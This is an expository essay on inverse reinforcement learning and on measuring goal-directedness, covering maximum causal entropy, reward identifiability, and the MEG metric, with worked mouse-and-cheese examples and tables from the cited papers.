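These steps also make the observed actions as probable as possible, so the method is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. Viewing it this way lets an observer replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The entropy argument then no longer applies, but the primer reports that the method still tends to work. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the likelihood version to score the behaviour of payment fraudsters, conditioning each action on the state in which the fraudster took it.

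Whether the optimisation problem is convex, and so has no misleading local optima, depends on the variables used. Ziebart and colleagues call it convex in the 2010 paper, where the variables are the probabilities of whole action sequences, P(A‖S). Expected features are a linear function of these probabilities. The primer's description, "not convex in general", applies to the separate probabilities at each step. Expected features aren't linear in these, because the chance of reaching a junction and then turning left is a product of two unknowns. Alkır and colleagues use a third set of variables, the long-run frequencies of state–action pairs.

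### The worst-case guarantee

Log loss, a common way to score predictions, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Ziebart and colleagues proved that maximum causal entropy has the lowest possible worst-case log loss.

Prediction can be treated as a game in which the predictor announces its probabilities and an opponent then chooses the agent's true behaviour from those with the observed feature averages. If the predictor uses the soft-optimal policy, its expected loss is V at the starting state minus θ times those averages. Both terms are fixed, so the loss is the same whichever behaviour the opponent chooses, and it equals the policy's causal entropy. Any other prediction has a higher expected loss when the agent follows the soft-optimal policy, so no alternative can have a lower worst-case loss.

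The guarantee requires four things:

- The observer knows the environment's transition probabilities.
- The feature averages are exact, and not estimates from a few runs.
- The predictor sees states as they arrive and uses only what it has seen.
- Some policy that gives every action a positive probability has those averages.

The second condition never holds exactly in practice. Ziebart and colleagues suggest allowing small mismatches, which amounts to penalising large weights.

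Nothing on this list requires the agent to have a goal. The opponent could choose a sprinkler on a faulty timer, and the bound would hold for it as well as for Mr Jones. A low log loss is therefore weak evidence of purpose on its own. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) instead compares predictions based on a stated goal with chance.

### A gamble the agent can't control

Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble worth +2 or −2 with equal chance, and β is 1. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, the same as the safe action, so maximum causal entropy gives each action a probability of 0.5.

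An earlier method, from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives a different answer. It applies ordinary maximum entropy to whole trajectories and weights each trajectory by the probability of its chance events times the exponential of its total reward.

| Trajectory | Probability of chance events | Exponential of reward | Weight | Share of total |
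|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Gamble and win | 0.5 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.78 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The gamble's share is 0.79, even though it is worth no more than the safe action. The weights also imply that an agent who gambles wins 98% of the time. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues traced the error to the way the method values an action, which is as if the agent could choose any possible outcome in exchange for a penalty of minus the logarithm of its probability. Here a win carries a penalty of 0.69 and a reward of 2.

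The 2008 paper presents this weighting as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. The formula it approximates has a related flaw, because it assumes that the outcome of every chance event is fixed in advance and that the agent plans around it. This does give the gamble a probability of 0.5, but only because the agent gambles 88% of the time when it is going to win and 12% of the time when it is going to lose.

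The primer gives a more extreme example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a penalty of 100. With no discounting, whole-trajectory weighting gives the shortcut a probability of one third, because the penalty reduces the bad trajectory's weight to almost nothing and only the successful one counts towards the shortcut's total. With heavy discounting, the shortcut becomes more likely than the safe path. Under maximum causal entropy, the shortcut's probability is practically zero, since its expected reward is −49.5.

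The two methods agree when every action has only one possible outcome, which may be why the older formula is still used. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the 2008 method with handling randomness in the environment, but that is where the method fails. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) defines its expert as an agent that maximises reward plus the entropy of its policy, but writes the probability of a trajectory in the 2008 form. In the gamble, the definition gives 0.5 and the formula gives 0.79. The error is harmless in a simulator without randomness, but not in general.

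### Taxi drivers

Ordinary maximum entropy suited the driving problem that Ziebart and colleagues designed it for in 2008, because a driver who turns left reliably ends up on the road to the left. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They treated the map's more than 300,000 road segments as states and described each route by 22 features, such as road type, speed and kinds of turn. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips.

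Given a trip's start and destination, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, against 72% for the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route and 51% for the next best method, which also learned drivers' preferences from their behaviour. Most of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning these preferences, and less from using maximum entropy.

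Later results show how much this depends on the activity. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues report in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that adding context such as congestion and time of day raised the shared distance to 82.6%. A model that predicted each turn from the driver's recent road segments or location and the destination reached about 62%. The researchers then tried to predict how 12,248 people in an American survey spent a day. Their model needed 118.3 bits to encode a day's activities, only 3.5% fewer than the 122.6 bits for a simple model of which activity follows which, even though theirs also used each person's demographic details and the time of day. A driver's destination explains most of a route, and the survey had no comparable information.

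### Three simulated experiments

The 2010 paper tests the causal version, using only simulated data, in three settings where actions have uncertain results or the agent can't see everything.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter subject to random disturbances. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller, producing five flawed demonstrations of 100 steps each. They then inferred a cost function from the demonstrations and built the best controller for it, which outperformed the demonstrations when scored by the true cost. Maximum margin planning, a competing method, did badly because it looks for costs under which the demonstrations are optimal, and no such costs existed. The result shows that an observer can recover a useful goal from flawed attempts, but the flaws here were random noise around an optimal controller, which is a favourable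 case.

The pursuit experiment placed three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's attempted moves succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, and its preference for sharing a square with each of the others ranged from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like). Agents could not capture each other, so they kept moving after they met. In some cases, one fugitive helped its pursuer corner another fugitive that the pursuer wanted more.

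Ziebart and colleagues generated six settings, and in each they trained on five runs of 40 steps and tested on a sixth run. Maximum causal entropy consistently gave higher probability to the agents' actual moves than a version of the whole-trajectory method did. This is the most direct test of the causal part, since both methods used the same features and differed in how they handled chance. It is also reasonably fair, because the agents weren't soft-optimal. Each choice came from a plan that was optimal for a randomly drawn time horizon. The weakness is that inferring several agents' goals at once is no longer a convex problem, so the fitted policies may not be the best available.

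In the diagnosis experiment, a mechanic tested or replaced parts of a car until it started, without being able to see which parts had failed. Each action had a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a time requirement, so the weights on these could in principle distinguish an honest mechanic from a busy or greedy one. Ziebart and colleagues generated the mechanic's choices by adding Gaussian noise to the true value of each action and taking the highest. Their model predicted the choices better than one that counted past behaviour, even with a tenth of the training data. They scored only the predictions and didn't report whether the model had identified the mechanic's motive.

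*Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) also used data on real behaviour, from taxi drivers and weeks of indoor pedestrian movement. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) later extended the theory to computing equilibrium strategies in sequential games.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

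Under soft-optimality, a reward of zero everywhere no longer explains all behaviour, because it predicts an agent that acts uniformly at random. Maximising causal entropy selects a single policy, but the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many rewards could still explain what an expert does.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an extreme case where the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. At the maze junction, the reward is −0.22 for turning left and −1.61 for turning right. Taking exponentials recovers the agent's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the fit is perfect. A reward defined this way fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even one that serves no purpose, because it only restates the policy's probabilities.

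A less artificial example is a button that turns on a lamp. The lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the agent presses the button and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the agent values a lit lamp at 1. Pressing is worth 0.8 more than not pressing, so a soft-optimal agent with β = 1 presses with probability 0.69. An agent that doesn't care about the lamp but values each button press at 0.8 behaves identically.

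If the button is disconnected, so that the lamp lights half the time whatever the agent does, the agent that values light presses with probability 0.5 once it has learned about the change. The agent that enjoys pressing still presses with probability 0.69. The two rewards fit the old behaviour equally well but make different predictions in the new environment, just as Mr Jones and the faulty timer would respond differently to a new lawn. The log-probability reward gives every state a soft value of zero, so it always predicts the same behaviour however the environment responds, as if the agent were the timer.

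Rawat and Rust also describe a general way to build such rewards. For any function h of the state, they add a bonus to each action's reward, equal to the expected discounted value of h at the next state minus its value at the current state. The policy doesn't change because the bonuses mostly cancel over a sequence of steps. The primer's proof shows that the policy stays the same in every environment if the bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches. But if the observer has averaged the bonus using the old transition probabilities, the policy can be wrong when those probabilities change.

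The best way to identify an agent's reward is to change its environment and observe how it behaves. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an agent's behaviour in two environments determines its reward, up to a constant, provided that the effects of its actions differ enough between them. Economists often can't experiment, so they assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, such as doing nothing, and infer the other rewards from that. If the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly, but it may mispredict behaviour in a new environment.

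Whether a reward that merely fits the data is good enough depends on the question. Researchers used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million Google Maps trips, fitting a reward with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Such a reward is good enough there because roads change little from one day to the next. Another study in Rawat and Rust's survey set out to predict how Danes would respond to untried car taxes, which requires more than a reward that fits. Some predictions about new conditions are still safe because they are the same for every reward that fits.

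Recent work on very large populations has the same problem. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) replaces a short list of features with a broad family of reward functions, and uses causal entropy to choose among the policies that fit. A broader family can match the expert more closely, but it also contains more rewards that match equally well. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning makes this ambiguity more explicit by giving every candidate reward a probability, but when the primer appeared in 2022, researchers had demonstrated it only on fairly simple problems.

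### Where the randomness comes from

Economists independently arrived at the same formula for choice probabilities but interpret it differently. In John Rust's 1987 model, people always choose the best action, but their preferences shift from moment to moment in ways the observer can't see. If these hidden shifts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choices look exactly soft-optimal to the observer. The mechanic experiment used Gaussian noise, which is similar, so the hypothesis being tested was nearly built into the experiment.

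In the economists' interpretation, an agent takes an unlikely action only when its hidden preference for that action is strong. The average hidden bonus for a chosen action is minus the logarithm of its probability. At the maze junction, that is 1.61 for right turns and 0.22 for left turns. The average over all turns is 0.50, which is the entropy of the choice. The apparent bonus for being unpredictable is therefore the average of rewards that the observer can't see.

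The primer describes the agent differently, as one that receives a bonus for randomising and whose lapses are random mistakes. Rawat and Rust object that it isn't clear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. That seems right about people, and it counts against treating the bonus as part of their goal, though robot designers sometimes add such a bonus to encourage exploration. The objection doesn't apply to the 2010 derivation, because the entropy there describes the observer's uncertainty, and the agent need not value it.

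The difference matters considerably for judging purpose, even though the record of the agent's turns is the same either way. On the primer's reading, a right turn at the junction is a mistake, while an economist would say the agent had a good reason to turn right that nobody else could see.

Soft value also depends, oddly, on how the observer counts options. The 2008 paper describes three routes from A to B with equal reward, two of which share their first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third, so the agent takes the shared road two thirds of the time. The rival method compares only the best route available after each turn, so it gives the shared road a probability of one half. Ziebart and colleagues count the equal split among routes as an advantage, and it is a sensible default for three separate routes. But if the two routes that share a road differ only in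 lane, few drivers would take that road twice as often as the third route because of it.

### Systematic errors

People also make mistakes that are neither random nor a sign of hidden preferences. A soft-optimal agent's mistakes become exponentially rarer as the loss in expected reward grows, and making a mistake once doesn't make the agent more likely to repeat it. Many human errors don't fit this pattern.

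A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge has closed might take a detour that is worse by 3 units of reward. A soft-optimal driver with β = 1 would choose the detour about 5% of the time, and the probability of choosing it ten days in a row would be less than 1 in 10 trillion. To fit that record, the method will adjust the weights until the detour looks attractive, which represents the driver's false belief as a preference. The economists' version has the same difficulty, since it assumes that hidden preferences are independent from one moment to the next. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say it is made for computational reasons.

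False beliefs about chance cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent in the gamble believes that it wins 80% of the time, when it really wins half. It values the gamble at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so it gambles with probability 0.77. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the true odds will infer a taste for gambling worth 1.2. The probability of 0.77 is also close to the 0.79 that whole-trajectory weighting gave, so that method could approximately describe an overoptimistic agent, even though it misdescribes one that understands chance.

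An observer generally can't infer both beliefs and rewards from the same choices. The usual solution is to assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, but an observer who already knows the goal can avoid it. In a study of professional tennis players that they cite, the reward was 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers knew the reward and restricted the form the beliefs could take. They could then use the players' choices of where to serve to infer how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed.

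## Telling purposeful behaviour from incidental behaviour

Causal entropy measures how hard an agent is to predict, but an agent can be easy to predict without pursuing anything. Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse can tell which, and it moves once. Compare three mice:

- The seeker heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on.
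- The left-turner always goes left.
- The coin-flipper goes left or right at random.

Low entropy is not a sign of purpose. To an observer who knows where the cheese is, the seeker's choice has an entropy of 0.50 nats, the left-turner's has zero and the coin-flipper's has 0.69. The left-turner finds the cheese only half the time, as often as the coin-flipper, even though its choice has the lowest entropy.

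In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) to separate such cases. MEG measures how much better than chance the best-fitting soft-optimal policy for a goal predicts an agent's actions. If the goal is to get the cheese, the seeker scores 0.19 and the other two mice score zero.

### The intentional stance

MEG is based on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Under the physical stance, we work from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. Under the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer built it to do. Under the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system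 really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all that having them means.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because only the laws explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical description, "heat when it's too cold", is about as simple as the purposeful one, "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo is at the opposite extreme from the stone, because a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

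On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour, and MEG quantifies this.

### Calculating the score

To test a goal, we need to know how an agent with that goal would behave. Assuming perfect behaviour would be too strict, since the seeker misses the cheese one time in five. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could earn, they take the policy with the highest causal entropy that earns it. In an MDP, these are the soft-optimal policies, one for each value of the rationality parameter β, and soft value iteration computes them. MEG uses whichever one best predicts the agent:

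MEG = max over β of the average of Σₜ [ln P_β(aₜ given sₜ) − ln(1/k)].

Here k is the number of available actions, so ln(1/k) is the log probability of each action if the agent chose uniformly at random. The average is over the agent's own behaviour.

Let the cheese be worth +1 and missing it −1. A soft-optimal mouse then heads for the cheese with probability

q = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)).

**The seeker.** The best prediction is q = 0.8, which requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2 = 0.69. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Chance gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference is 0.19. The seeker's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (MacDermott and colleagues label this policy 0.8, but that is its probability of getting the cheese.)

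**The left-turner** heads for the cheese when the cheese is on the left and away from it otherwise. The average log probability is 0.5 ln q + 0.5 ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5, where β = 0. The maximum is −0.69, the same as chance, so MEG is zero.

**The coin-flipper.** It also heads for the cheese half the time, so the calculation is identical and MEG is again zero.

The left-turner's behaviour is perfectly regular, but a desire for cheese gives no reason to go left when the cheese is on the right.

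In general, the best-fitting soft-optimal policy for a known goal achieves the same average utility as the agent, and its log loss on the agent's actions equals its own causal entropy. MEG is therefore the entropy of random behaviour minus the highest entropy of any policy that achieves the agent's average utility. It can't exceed the gap between the entropy of random behaviour and the agent's own entropy, so a high MEG requires low entropy. For the seeker, that gap is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19, and its MEG for getting cheese is also 0.19. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a high MEG, though, since the left-turner has a gap of 0.69 but a MEG of 0 for the same goal.

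### Properties of MEG

Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β changes to compensate. Adding a constant has no effect either. If a method fixes β at 1, however, multiplying the utilities does change the score. A mouse that always gets the cheese then has an average log probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities, to +2 for getting the cheese and −2 for missing it, raises this to −0.018, so the mouse would seem more purposeful just because the units had changed.

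The score is never negative, since β = 0 always reproduces chance. An agent reaches the maximum, ln k per decision, if it follows the only optimal policy. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. Scores add up over decisions, so a long task can produce a much higher score than a short one, which can make comparisons between tasks of different lengths misleading.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that behaviour is goal-directed rather than random. At 0.19 nats per choice, each choice by the seeker multiplies the odds that its behaviour is goal-directed by about 1.2 on average, so it takes about 24 choices to reach odds of 100 to 1.

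An observer often has a record of choices but not the policy behind them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest averaging over the record and call the resulting estimate unbiased. It is unbiased if the observer chooses β beforehand, but choosing the β that best fits the record inflates the score. An extreme β perfectly predicts whatever the coin-flipper does on a single trial and gives a score of 0.69, though the true value is zero. Over ten trials, the coin-flipper still scores about 0.05 on average. The error shrinks as the record gets longer.

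An agent scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. Every policy earns the same average utility for such a goal, and the one with the highest entropy acts at random, so MEG compares a random policy with itself. This is where MEG depends on probabilistic causality, and it is why the agent with the harmless action in the hidden-context example scores zero for reward.

A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 has β = −ln 2 and the same score as the mouse that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues justify this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely an agent's results are to be accidental, and regularly missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than regularly finding it. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than random. Without this change, a high score shows that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not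 whether the mouse wants to reach or avoid it.

### Known and unknown goals

When the goal is known, MacDermott and colleagues find β the way Ziebart and colleagues fit reward weights, with the goal's utility as the only feature and β as its weight. The algorithm raises β while the agent achieves more utility than the soft-optimal policy and lowers it while the agent achieves less. The search can't get stuck at a local peak, because predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies. For a perfect agent, β grows without limit, but the score still converges.

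Often the observer only suspects what the goal is. For example, a content recommender might be influencing its users' preferences in some unknown direction. The observer then chooses target variables, and MEG is the highest score for any utility function of those variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the observer needs to try only three functions, since the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer missing it or not care. In larger problems, a neural network assigns the utilities, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

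The score may also be high for things that an agent pursues only as a means. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if some intermediate variables screen off an agent's decisions from a target, the agent's score for the intermediates is at least as high as its score for the target. Any utility function over the target can be converted into one over the intermediates by giving each intermediate outcome the average utility that follows from it. Because the intermediates screen off the decisions, this average doesn't depend on how the agent reached the intermediate outcome. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction based on the target can also be made from the intermediates.

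MacDermott and colleagues call these intermediates pseudo-terminal goals. In the earlier lamp example, if the button affects the light only through the current in a wire, the agent that values light scores at least as high for current as for light, although it doesn't value current. The theorem also means that an observer needn't wait for distant outcomes, because an agent working towards something next week will show at least as much goal-directedness towards the state of the world tomorrow.

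The theorem doesn't apply to the seeker's position in the corridor. Whether the seeker gets the cheese depends on the cheese's position as well as its own, so the seeker's position alone doesn't screen off its choice. The seeker ends up on each side half the time and scores zero for every goal that concerns only its position.

### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than its chosen move would. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. For the unknown-goal score, a small neural network assigned utilities to the squares.

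In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but acted at random some of the time, at rates from 0.1 to 0.9. As the rate rose, the known-goal score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the unknown-goal score fell from 26.1 to 0.09. The known-goal score was already low at a rate of 0.1, probably because it depends only on the average reward earned, and a few random steps near a cliff lower that average sharply. The network used for the unknown-goal score could assign high utility to the squares on the agent's usual route, whether or not they brought any reward.

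The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal gives weaker evidence of purpose because more policies achieve it by accident. Suppose an agent must choose one of ten boxes and always picks the same one. If only that box holds a prize, the agent's score for the goal of getting a prize is ln 10 = 2.30. If five boxes hold prizes, a prize-seeker could have picked any of them, and the score falls to ln(10/5) = 0.69. With prizes in nine boxes, it is 0.11.

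The unknown-goal score stays high for a related reason. An agent that always picks the same one of five winning boxes looks like it wants that particular box, and this narrower goal still scores 2.30. In CliffWorld, the optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy's behaviour better than the true reward did.

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the true reward decreased as the task became easier, but the score rose again between three goal squares and four. The unknown-goal score is a maximum over every function the network can represent, so it shouldn't be lower than the score for the true reward if the network can represent that reward. With one goal square it is lower, apparently because the search stopped before reaching the maximum.

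Both experiments ran on a personal laptop, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in large environments. The calculation also requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent aren't enough. But the observer needs no causal diagram and doesn't have to worry about hidden confounders, because running a policy shows its effects directly.

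### Comparing agents with devices

MEG compares a goal with pure chance. Six years earlier, Orseau and colleagues had compared goals with a stronger rival, a "device" that responds mechanically to its surroundings. They start with even odds that a system is an agent or a device. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) / [P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device)].

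Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle chooses its next move using only its last move and what is directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, which makes about 300 trillion deterministic devices. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle's goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it usually makes the best move towards that balloon but sometimes makes another. Orseau and colleagues averaged over all the devices for the first hypothesis, and over all the balloons and error rates for the second. The table shows the total log loss under each hypothesis, where lower is better.

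| Movement | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing target partway | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the straight run to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.9 gives odds of nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as goal-directed because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. In the run where the triangle changed target, the observer had to allow agents to switch goals in order to class the triangle as one. Otherwise, the loss under the agent explanation was 92.1, and the device explanation fit better.

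The random run shows why a comparison with chance is useful. Orseau and colleagues' method gives a 92% probability that the run came from a device. But neither hypothesis explains the run, because guessing each of the four moves with probability 1/4 gives a loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is lower than the loss under either hypothesis.

MEG has the opposite weakness. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, the left-turner finds it 90% of the time, and its score for cheese is 0.37. The rule "always go left" predicts the left-turner's behaviour perfectly, for a gain of 0.69 over chance, but MEG does not test that rule. A thorough observer would compare the goal with both chance and simple rules.

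### Goal-directedness without a stated goal

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks like the product of some goal, without saying which. They sample policies in three ways:

- Pick a policy at random.
- Pick a reward function at random, then find a near-optimal policy for it.
- Do the same with a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward except in a few places.

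A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under one of these procedures to its probability under a less goal-directed one.

For example, suppose an agent can move between two rooms, and in each room it can stay or switch. There are four deterministic policies, each with probability 0.25 under random choice. The reward for each of the four moves is drawn between −1 and 1, and the agent cares equally about every future step. Settling in room A has a 0.354 probability of being the best policy, settling in room B has the same probability, and alternating forever has a probability of 0.292. Dividing by 0.25 gives scores of 1.42 for settling in a particular room and 1.17 for alternating. Staying in whichever room the agent starts in scores zero, because one room is always better to stay in than the other.

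These probabilities cannot be calculated in larger problems, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to recognise which procedure produced a policy. If it gives probability p to the more goal-directed procedure, the score is p/(1 − p). They tested this on 10,000 small problems with ten states and four actions, where the agent could stay put in any state. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put, which random policies did more often than optimal ones. Policies that passed through states with many exits also looked more goal-directed.

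The approach has worked less well elsewhere. With the same clues, the classifier couldn't reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones. In a taxi simulation, a different classifier separated them, but it labelled policies trained on the taxi's own fairly sparse reward as products of ordinary rewards. Xu and Rivera call the taxi results inconclusive. They also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-2-7B, on maths problems, and a classifier using its activations could identify whether the training signal came from one token, ten tokens or all of them. This may reflect how much feedback the model received rather than whether it acquired a goal.

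A policy scores highly on Xu and Rivera's measure if it is optimal for many reward functions, whereas it scores highly on MEG if it does well on one goal that few other policies achieve.

### Choosing the variables

MEG scores depend heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. The ranking of the left-turner and the seeker reverses if the target is the mouse's final position instead of the cheese.

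| Mouse | Entropy | MEG for cheese | MEG for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Left-turner | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

The left-turner gets the highest possible score for position, because the goal of being on the left predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the utility function can be any function of them. They say that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its output text wouldn't be very informative.

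Their solution is to leave an agent's actions out of the target variables. This doesn't completely work in a corridor or a grid, where the agent's position reveals which way it moved. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, but "be on the left" is already about as simple as a goal can be.

The opposite error is to leave out the variable that matters. An observer who recorded only the seeker's position would see no evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as measuring the evidence a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that an agent has no goal.

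### When circumstances change

Even with sensible variables, the score describes an agent only in the circumstances where the observer measured it. If the cheese were always on the left, the left-turner would score 0.69 for cheese, the same as a mouse that would follow the cheese anywhere. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores, because policies that differ only in the first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment.

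One way to tell purposeful behaviour from incidental behaviour is to change the environment and see whether the system adapts. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of test in *Discovering Agents*, where they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One of their examples is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They criticise Orseau and colleagues' approach for considering only what a system actually does, which could make such a rock look like an agent. The same criticism applies to MEG if the observer measures it in a single environment.

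Kenton and colleagues also describe a mouse on ice that has a 25% chance of sliding the opposite way from where it aims. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so aiming right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, aiming right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will now aim left. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of adaptation to distinguish directed influence on an outcome from incidental influence.

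Kenton and colleagues' test excludes some systems that seem goal-directed. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, and a trained policy doesn't adapt once training stops. They reply that the designers would have built a different thermostat, and that retraining would have produced a different policy. The agent in these cases is the system together with the process that created it.

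MacDermott worked on both papers, and in the later one MacDermott and colleagues criticise the earlier definition. To apply it, someone must label certain variables as "mechanisms", and whether a causal model counts as containing an agent can depend on those labels. The definition also gives only a yes or no answer. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might combine the strengths of both approaches, but leave this for future work.

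Interventions help an observer identify an agent's goal, but knowing the goal may not be enough to predict behaviour in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the environment where observers have studied it, the first treatment succeeds 60% of the time and the second 40%. Patients then start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one causal model of the disease, the first treatment now succeeds 80% of the time and the second 20%. Under another, the first succeeds 40% of the time and the second 80%. Both models fit every earlier observation, so observers can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which one it relies on, even if they know that its goal is to make treatment succeed.

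Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in such cases. Ruling one out is generally easier when the new condition was already common in the old environment. Their results assume that the AI chooses optimally and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where observers studied it, so a less competent system could be even harder to predict.

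### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a system fits the observer's chosen model, not a property of the system itself. They support this with several variations on the mouse-and-cheese example.

In one variation there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that MacDermott and colleagues' definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. They accept that the formal score is zero, but argue that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviour would be equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues could reply that this mistakes a lack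 of evidence for perfect evidence. A score of zero means that assuming the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance, whatever the mouse does.

In another variation, a stone replaces the mouse. It has only one possible action, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0. The score is also zero if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, because every policy then earns the same utility. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the verdict on the black hole case depends on how we formalise "affecting" the outcome, but the calculation gives zero however we draw the causal diagram. They describe this group of problems as technical and easy to address.

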